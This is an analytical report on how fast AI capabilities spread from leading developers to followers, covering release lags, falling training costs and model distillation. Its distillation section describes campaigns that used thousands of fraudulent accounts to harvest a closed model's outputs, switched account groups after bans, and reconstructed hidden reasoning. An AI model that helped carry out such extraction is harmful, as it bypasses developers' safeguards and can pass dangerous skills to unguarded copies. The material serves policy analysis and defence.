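DeepSeek already had some of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, it had published a reinforcement learning method that has a model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer based on how it compares with the others. DeepSeek applied this method directly to the base version of V3, using simple rules to check whether each answer was correct and in the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6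 percent to 71 percent.

This first model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added some 200,000 on other subjects. It then retrained the base model on all of them and applied another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a paper describing these steps.

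In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics problems and the December version of o1 scored 79.2. The two were also nearly equal on another mathematics test and in competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5 percent to 75.7, and on a test of short factual questions, 30.1 to 47. So DeepSeek had matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, which is where its training rewards worked best.

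Even in this well-documented case, the lag depends on which models one compares. R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview, the figure Raschka uses. But DeepSeek had released its own preview in November, only 69 days after the o1 preview, and it beat that model on the AIME problems. R1 came out 46 days after the full o1, although OpenAI had already published strong scores for an unreleased version in September.

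DeepSeek clearly learned from OpenAI, since its paper credits o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. (OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be more direct copying.) But DeepSeek had developed its algorithm before o1 appeared. It might have found the same use for the algorithm without o1, though nobody can say how much later.

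### Matching models on the same day

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI scored them 155.9 and 155.3 on its index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on February 19 with 156.6. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error, so three companies had reached effectively the same level within two weeks.

The three companies must have been working in parallel. They can't have caught up by studying each other's new models, because developing a frontier model takes months and two of these came out on the same day. Some may have released a nearly finished model early after hearing that a rival was about to publish. If so, the release dates make their progress look more closely matched than it was, but all three still had a model of about the same strength nearly ready.

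Another pair of models appeared in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The British institute counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so OpenAI had little chance to learn from its outputs. OpenAI also had hardly any time to use what it learned.

A company can develop its current model without looking at its rivals' and still use an idea it copied from one of them a year earlier. By 2026 all three companies were training reasoning models of the kind that o1 had introduced, and researchers who move between companies take what they know with them. Had Anthropic cancelled Opus 4.6 in January, the frontier in February would have been the same, but all three models might have come later if OpenAI had kept the idea behind o1 secret in 2024.

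### Do developers respond to stronger rivals?

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for a general pattern in ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models from 59 organisations, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

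Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. These developers are close behind, since on the Elo scale used in chess, a model with a 100-point lead should win only about 64 percent of comparisons with the lower-rated model.

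The main regression concerns what happens when a developer replaces its best model. For each category, it relates the improvement Δθ to the old model's gap g behind the best rival:

Δθ = η + γ + βg + ε.

Here η removes each developer's usual rate of improvement in that category, γ removes changes across the whole category in that quarter, and ε is the error. Across 106 replacements by 12 developers, β was 0.48. For example, if a developer was ten points further behind in coding, its next model's coding score improved by about 4.8 points more.

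That looks like followers chasing leaders. But a gap can be large because the rival is strong or because the developer's own model is weak, so Raman and colleagues separated the two:

θ_new = α + λ + ρθ_old + δθ_rival + ε.

The terms α and λ serve the same purposes as η and γ, except that λ is one average per quarter for all categories. If developers closed about half of any gap, whatever its cause, δ would be about 0.48. The estimate was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest negative effect to a positive one of about 0.15. The estimate of ρ was 0.36, so when a model was ten points weaker than usual in a category, its successor tended to be only 3.6 points weaker than usual.

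Developers improved most where their own models had been weak, and a stronger rival did not predict a stronger next model. Some of the first effect may be a statistical artefact. Each developer replaced its best model only about nine times on average, and with so few replacements, regressions that allow for each developer's own average tend to make weaknesses look more temporary than they are. This bias should affect the result on rivals less.

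The result still doesn't rule out imitation. Raman and colleagues measured the rival's strength just before the new model took over, when the developer had probably finished most of its training, so they could easily have missed a response that took six months. The quarterly average λ also includes any improvement that every developer makes in every category at once, which is roughly what the spread of reasoning models produced. The regression can therefore detect a developer copying a rival's particular strength in coding, but not the whole industry adopting the leader's best idea.

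The paper's theoretical model gives another explanation for crowding. In this model, what a developer can build depends only on its own investment, and developers learn nothing from each other. Gaps can still close because each additional unit of investment yields less improvement, and leading developers reach these diminishing returns first. Short lags therefore don't prove that followers are copying.

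### The general level and the frontier

The lags support one version of the claim fairly well, that the most permissive developer sets the industry's general level of capability. When one company releases a new capability, its American rivals usually have something similar within weeks or a few months. Anyone can download a comparable model within about a year at most, though some skills take longer than others. A single company that refuses to build the capability reduces the number of developers who have it by one, but has little influence on whether it becomes common.

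A company can match its rivals quickly without ever advancing the frontier itself. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" while the best closed models make new tasks possible. AISI has found closed models ahead in cyber capability ever since it began testing in 2023. A permissive developer that stays four months behind may determine how soon everyone can use a capability without affecting when it first appears.

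How much a leader could delay the frontier by stopping depends on how fast the follower progresses without it. Suppose the follower is four months behind. If it keeps progressing at the same speed, the frontier stands still for four months, and each later advance comes four months later than it would have. If the follower moves at half speed because it has nobody to learn from, it takes eight months to draw level, and two years after the stop the frontier is 16 months late. The lag is four months in both cases, so measuring the lag cannot show which is closer to the truth.

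The estimates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* imply something like the slower case. If a follower starts four to eight months behind and needs about a year to catch a leader that has stopped, it is moving at between a third and two thirds of the leader's former speed.

GPT-4 is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly rivals catch up. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model, including OpenAI's own later ones, scored higher for roughly a year. Rivals took that long to pass OpenAI even though its best public score barely rose. But those rivals had much less money and computing power than the companies chasing the leader in 2026.

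## Why does a known capability become cheaper to reproduce?

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics, probably with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that. Savings of this size matter because a permissive developer may not have enough chips and money to reproduce a known capability right away. If doing so gets cheaper every year, the developer may only have to wait.

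Training costs were falling long before DeepSeek. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to recognise what is in a photograph, with 93 percent accuracy on the standard ImageNet collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

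### Effective compute

A developer turns money into a capable model in two steps. It buys computation, and the quality of the chips determines how many operations it gets per dollar. It then uses the operations to train a model, and its algorithms and data determine how much performance it gets from them. Pilz and colleagues write this as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the result. Both functions improve over time.

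Effective compute measures a training run by what it achieves:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency here is relative to an earlier method. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, its efficiency is 3, and a training run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. The developer can then train a stronger model on the same chips or match the old model's performance with a third of them.

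GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If better algorithms and data cut the operations needed for that level by two-thirds every year, and operations per dollar rise by 49 percent a year, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, each year. The 49 percent is the rate that Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. The cost would be $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.1 million after three. Over the three years, algorithms and data would reduce the cost by a factor of 27 and chips by a factor of 3.3. These figures cover a single successful run, without failed experiments or salaries.

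### Where the savings come from

In Epoch AI's data, chip performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A follower gets this saving only if it can buy the new chips.

Better data may have saved more compute than better algorithms. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with publicly known methods and public datasets, choosing one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared how much compute the models needed to reach the same score on fairly easy tests. The 2025 methods cut the compute by a factor of 3.7, and the 2025 data cut it by a factor of 12. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were collecting pages from the whole web and using trained classifiers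 to pick the ones most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suspect that this filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from worse material too.

Methods also spread when companies publish them, though companies now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that improvements in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

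Finally, it helps to know that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company makes a breakthrough, others realise they can make it too and put their effort into it. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A team that knows an approach works can stop paying for others that might have turned out better. Nobody has estimated an annual rate for this saving.

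These causes don't all depend on the leader. Chips would keep improving if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped tomorrow, and academics would keep publishing better datasets. But a leader that never demonstrates a capability doesn't reveal that it is possible, and a leader that stops doing research gives departing employees fewer new methods to take with them. Its restraint would therefore slow the fall in costs but not end it.

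### The price of using a model

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, measures the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. The lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

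The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition drives the price down. Part of the 13-fold fall would then come from thinner profit margins rather than better technology. A reader of the article objected that companies may also be selling below cost with their investors' money.

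*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic improvement at about threefold a year, after restricting the analysis to open-weight models to control for competition and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute required for training halves every eight months, and with Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year.

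The three figures agree, but the price of using a model and the cost of training it can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, which makes training more expensive but the finished model cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier developers exceed the efficient amount by up to 100 times for this reason.

When a model becomes cheap to use, more customers get the capability, but the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Cheaper training lets more companies build their own models and decide what safeguards to include.

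### How fast does the cost of training fall?

Estimates of how fast training costs fall are much less certain, because many companies keep their training compute secret and benchmarks seldom stay useful for long. A common method is to pick a capability level and see how much less compute each new model needs to reach it. With so few models, this can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

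Statistical models of many AI systems at once give steadier results but rely on doubtful assumptions. An earlier paper by Anson Ho, who wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress*, treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. At fiftyfold a year, and with chips improving as before, the $100 million run would cost about $240 after three years, so the highest rates probably can't last.

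Some estimates are even higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gets its headline number by giving subjective weights to different capability levels. According to Epoch AI, the median across levels was 16-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- or fivefold yearly improvement using Meta's Llama models, with confidence intervals from onefold (no improvement) to tenfold.

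*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how a model's score on a broad knowledge test depends on its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year.

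They also tracked the smallest models that could reach a modest score that the best models had already passed in January 2023. The compute these models needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Such figures can mislead because they usually cover only the final model. As Ho points out, a much larger model, paid for by someone else, may have produced its training data.

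| Source | What it measures | Annual fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, writing for Epoch AI | Personal best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, weighted subjectively | About 60× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Llama models | 4× to 5× (1× to 10×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5× |
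| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public methods and data, very small models | 1.57× |

The lowest figure comes from controlled experiments, which leave out post-training and anything that companies keep secret. The highest comes from comparisons of released models, which may count tuning for particular benchmarks as efficiency. For a level of capability that rivals have recently reached, an efficiency gain of threefold to tenfold a year seems reasonable.

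### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found how much this matters when they tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and found that all the ones they tested had together reduced compute by less than a factor of 10.

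Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of various sizes with the Transformer, the architecture nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Learning to balance model size against the amount of training data had cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to roughly 3,400, which is most of the way to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

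The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the trend would change the result a lot. But if it is even roughly right, past rates of improvement are a poor guide to how cheaply a follower can copy a recent model. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so a developer trying to reproduce it gets no benefit from the 352-fold saving and gains only from improvements made since GPT-4.

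Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture-of-experts" models, Transformers that use only part of their network at a time. As these models get bigger, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Costs have still been falling recently, since Mertens and colleagues found their 3.5-fold rate when almost everyone already used Transformers. Better data and post-training are the more likely explanations.

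An improvement that works best in large training runs gives the richest developers the biggest performance gain. A small developer might never notice it, because it shows little benefit in small tests.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it requires less money. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can build a better model with the same amount of money.

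They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has a much stronger model, so it keeps its lead even though the capability has spread.

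AI developers' budgets have grown, and the leaders' have grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. So building a new frontier model has become more expensive even as matching an old one has become cheaper.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending now improves them little and small developers have caught up. Even without a ceiling, the leader's advantage can matter less for dangerous capabilities, because a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when better models exist. Pilz and colleagues hope leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for instance to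 find software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped design.

### From inability to delay

In the earlier example, a cautious developer stopped at a capability level of 70, and a permissive one was willing to go to 100 but could reach only 60. Greater efficiency raises the level the permissive developer can reach. If the cautious developer stays at 70, the frontier remains there until the permissive developer catches up, and can then rise as far as 100.

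The length of the delay depends on how much less the permissive developer can spend. If the leader's model cost K times the follower's budget, and the cost falls by a factor g each year, the follower must wait

T = ln K / ln g

years. The table assumes that the follower's budget stays the same and that chips improve by 49 percent a year.

| Annual fall in training compute | Wait if the follower can spend a tenth of the original cost | Wait if it can spend a hundredth |
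|---|---|---|
| 2× | 25 months | 51 months |
| 3× | 18 months | 37 months |
| 10× | 10 months | 20 months |

Most of these waits are much longer than the lags of roughly three to ten months measured between leading models and their followers, partly because followers' budgets grow. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and increases it fivefold a year, the wait is about 10 months at the threefold rate and 7 months at the tenfold rate. At the threefold rate, more than half of the catching up comes from the follower's extra compute. A permissive developer that cannot raise more money or get more chips would therefore take considerably longer to catch up than recent lags suggest.

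Even as costs fall, the frontier rises only when someone trains a model better than any before it, and that still takes a great deal of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that scale accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance at the start of the period they studied and 88 percent at the end. If every developer able to pass the frontier chose not to, cheaper training would at first only bring more developers up to the existing level.

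Each new developer that can reproduce a capability might also decide to go further, which increases the number of actors in the unilateralist's curse. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could then no longer control such models by monitoring large clusters of chips.

### Chips, experiments and running costs

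A lower price doesn't help a developer that can't buy enough chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Export controls cause part of the shortage, though Stewart (2026) cites trade data in *The Epoch Brief* suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

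SpaceXAI, by contrast, the developer that best fits the description of a permissive American company, owns that largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has so much capacity that it rents some to Anthropic and Google. A lack of chips has not kept it from taking the lead, and cheaper training would do little to change its position.

Experiments are another large cost. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The trends in training costs cover only the final run, and nobody has shown that the cost of experiments falls as quickly. MiniMax and Z.ai can often see from other companies' models what is possible, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently have to work out a good deal for themselves.

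After training a model, a developer needs chips to run it. Reasoning models cost more to run because they use more compute on every question, but by one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, reasoning is worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Differences in running capacity between developers will matter more as AI does more of the research. A follower might reproduce the leader's best model and still fall further behind, because the leader can use many more copies of it to develop the next one.

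## How much capability can followers copy through distillation?

A follower that cannot buy enough chips can still pay to use a model that runs on someone else's chips and train its own model on the output. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes this kind of distillation as a way for anyone to get more compute. If followers depend on distillation, a leader that withholds a model slows them down as well as itself.

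### How a model learns from a stronger one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, a "student" model learns to reproduce all the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the student's loss at that step is

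L = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the loss smaller.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, and the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. The loss is 0.37, and it would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Melbourne.

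A developer can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones, but companies that sell access to closed models do not supply the full probabilities. Their customers use an API, a channel through which software sends prompts and receives text. A follower can collect that text and train its student to predict it. If the teacher wrote token y, the loss is

L = −log q(y).

Each sample now contains much less information, because the student learns nothing about "Sydney" until the teacher happens to write it. Averaged over many samples, however, this loss differs from the first only by a constant that the student cannot affect. So training on text leads towards the same result but takes more data.

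A follower can also have the stronger model write practice problems, clean up existing data or grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. Writing problems takes only ordinary access, while grading requires querying the stronger model throughout training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese companies could afford to use the strongest American models as graders. Copied text helps most earlier in training, when the follower's model first learns to reason by imitation. That stage typically uses about a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.

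### Why developers hide the reasoning

A student model can imitate every step of a worked solution but only the result of a bare answer, so Google and Anthropic now show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much protection developers get from hiding their models' reasoning. They trained small open models on answers to 10,000 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. One of these models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 16.4 percent on a competition mathematics test after training on answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 52.4 percent when another model first filled in plausible reasoning for each answer.

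Some of that improvement came from DeepSeek, because the model that filled in the reasoning had learned to do so from R1's published reasoning. A second comparison used a much weaker model for this job. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 31.6 percent on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam when it trained on the reasoning this model filled in for GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and 19.7 percent when it trained on the weak model's own reasoning, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers evidently added something. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

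### What students gain and what they miss

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment in 2025, when it trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed for this at about 4 billion tokens, and gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME mathematics | GPQA science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
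| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students came fairly close to R1, and the smallest did much worse. Epoch AI also compared the students with models that reach similar scores through ordinary training. Distillation reduced the compute needed for initial training several-fold on the science questions, and by a factor of hundreds or more on an easier mathematics test. This wide range suggests that some students had mostly become good at a particular kind of test. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

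Distilled models are usually weakest at skills outside their training material. *Probing to Refine* (2026) describes distilled models that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail on the reverse problem, 3 + 2 = 5. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found a larger shortfall when the teacher had been heavily retrained on the target task. The student scored highest on that task but became much worse at others, as its teacher had. Learning from a general-purpose teacher raised a student's score on the target task from 19.3 to 31.3, and a teacher with lighter retraining passed on most of the benefit of heavy retraining without the damage.

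Student models can also apply what they learn to new tasks. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained students with 4 and 9 billion parameters on long tasks, during which they could consult a stronger closed model. It then tested them without the stronger model on two software benchmarks not used in training. The smaller student improved by about 5 points on each, and the larger one by 9.9 points on one and 4.4 on the other. A version that imitated the stronger model's responses did worse in training than one that used them to judge the student's own attempts.

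These students are tiny compared with the models Moonshot AI and DeepSeek sell, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large company gains. But they show that a follower's benchmark scores can overstate how much it has copied. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) makes the general point that equal scores on a test show nothing about abilities the test doesn't measure.

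### The accusations of 2026

In a memo sent on February 12, 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third parties, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters (*OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, The News).

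Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and account data, and in some cases other firms had seen the same users. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

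Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for a small experiment but would have a negligible effect on its next large model. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of training. Moonshot and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert did not consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' progress.

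The alleged volume then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
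| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |

DeepSeek's new total was about 80 times the February figure, so Lambert's judgment of the earlier number no longer settles the question. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company learned. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Because customers chose the questions, these answers may be less useful for training than answers to prompts that researchers chose carefully.

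Anthropic also warned that its safeguards do not carry over to a copied model. In its own research, distillation could help a model gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. A copy well below the frontier could therefore still add to the danger from misuse.

### Government action

The US government took up the companies' complaint in the spring. According to ASIS, a security industry association, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that foreign companies could use distillation to make products that seem comparable on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House hearing that month that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

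In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

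The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would be without it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted. Some details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the original R1, so it could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference.

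### Can developers stop it?

Anthropic now blocks requests that look like distillation, bans the accounts behind them and can demand proof of identity. It has also made Claude's reasoning harder to extract or use for training. These measures have had some effect. Z.ai stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after running into its safeguards, but then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second group.

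Some followers can obtain a leading model's outputs without querying it themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) concluded that the United States cannot win the contest over distillation. Lambert considered it nearly impossible to restrict distillation fully while companies sell API access.

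Developers can also alter a model's answers so that a student model learns less from them, as the American agencies recommended for suspected copiers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such defences with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion. With no defence, the teacher scored 87 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and its student scored 57. The stronger defence cut the student's score to 34 percent, but it recovered to 52 percent when the student gave more weight to the most useful examples. The defence also lowered the teacher's own score by 5 points and made it take nearly three times as long to produce its answers. If a developer altered every answer, paying customers would also get slower and less accurate answers, so withholding the model is still the only complete defence.

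### Can a student pass its teacher?

Pure imitation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. A follower can do better by discarding those mistakes. Suppose a teacher has a 60 percent chance of solving any problem. If it makes four independent attempts at each one and a program checks the answers, about 97 percent of the problems will have at least one correct solution. A student trained only on the correct solutions could score higher than 60 percent. Real gains are smaller because the teacher fails some problems on every attempt. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further without any teacher.

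Lambert believes something like this happened inside Anthropic, where a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model overtook the larger Opus model after learning from versions of Opus. Even a weak teacher can help. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters slightly improved a student's performance on unfamiliar text and practical tasks, though the student fit its training text slightly less well.

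So a cautious leader's published model does not limit how capable a permissive follower can become. In the earlier example, the cautious developer at level 70 might help the permissive one climb from 60 to 70, and then past 70, by selling access to its model.

### Would followers stall without the leader's models?

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It used this claim to argue for tighter chip export controls, and it competes with the companies it accused. Beren (2026) took the opposite view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, but also had an interest in the matter because the blogger's company, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs.

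In Beren's account, copied text mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Imitation gets it to that point quickly. After that, the model learns from its own attempts, which a rival's outputs cannot replace. A follower that couldn't copy the leader could let its model try each problem many times and train on the successes, or hire experts to write solutions, as American companies already do. Both would be slower or more expensive than copying.

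Beren's main example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate. But the American agencies allege that V3, R1-Zero's base model, had learned from American models. If they are right, R1-Zero shows only that a follower can do without copied reasoning, and the follower may still need to copy in other ways.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* directly compares learning with and without a stronger model on a small scale. The student scored 59.8 with the full method, in which it consulted the stronger model, and 52.1 when it learned from its own verified successes instead. The teacher helped, but the student achieved much of that performance without it.

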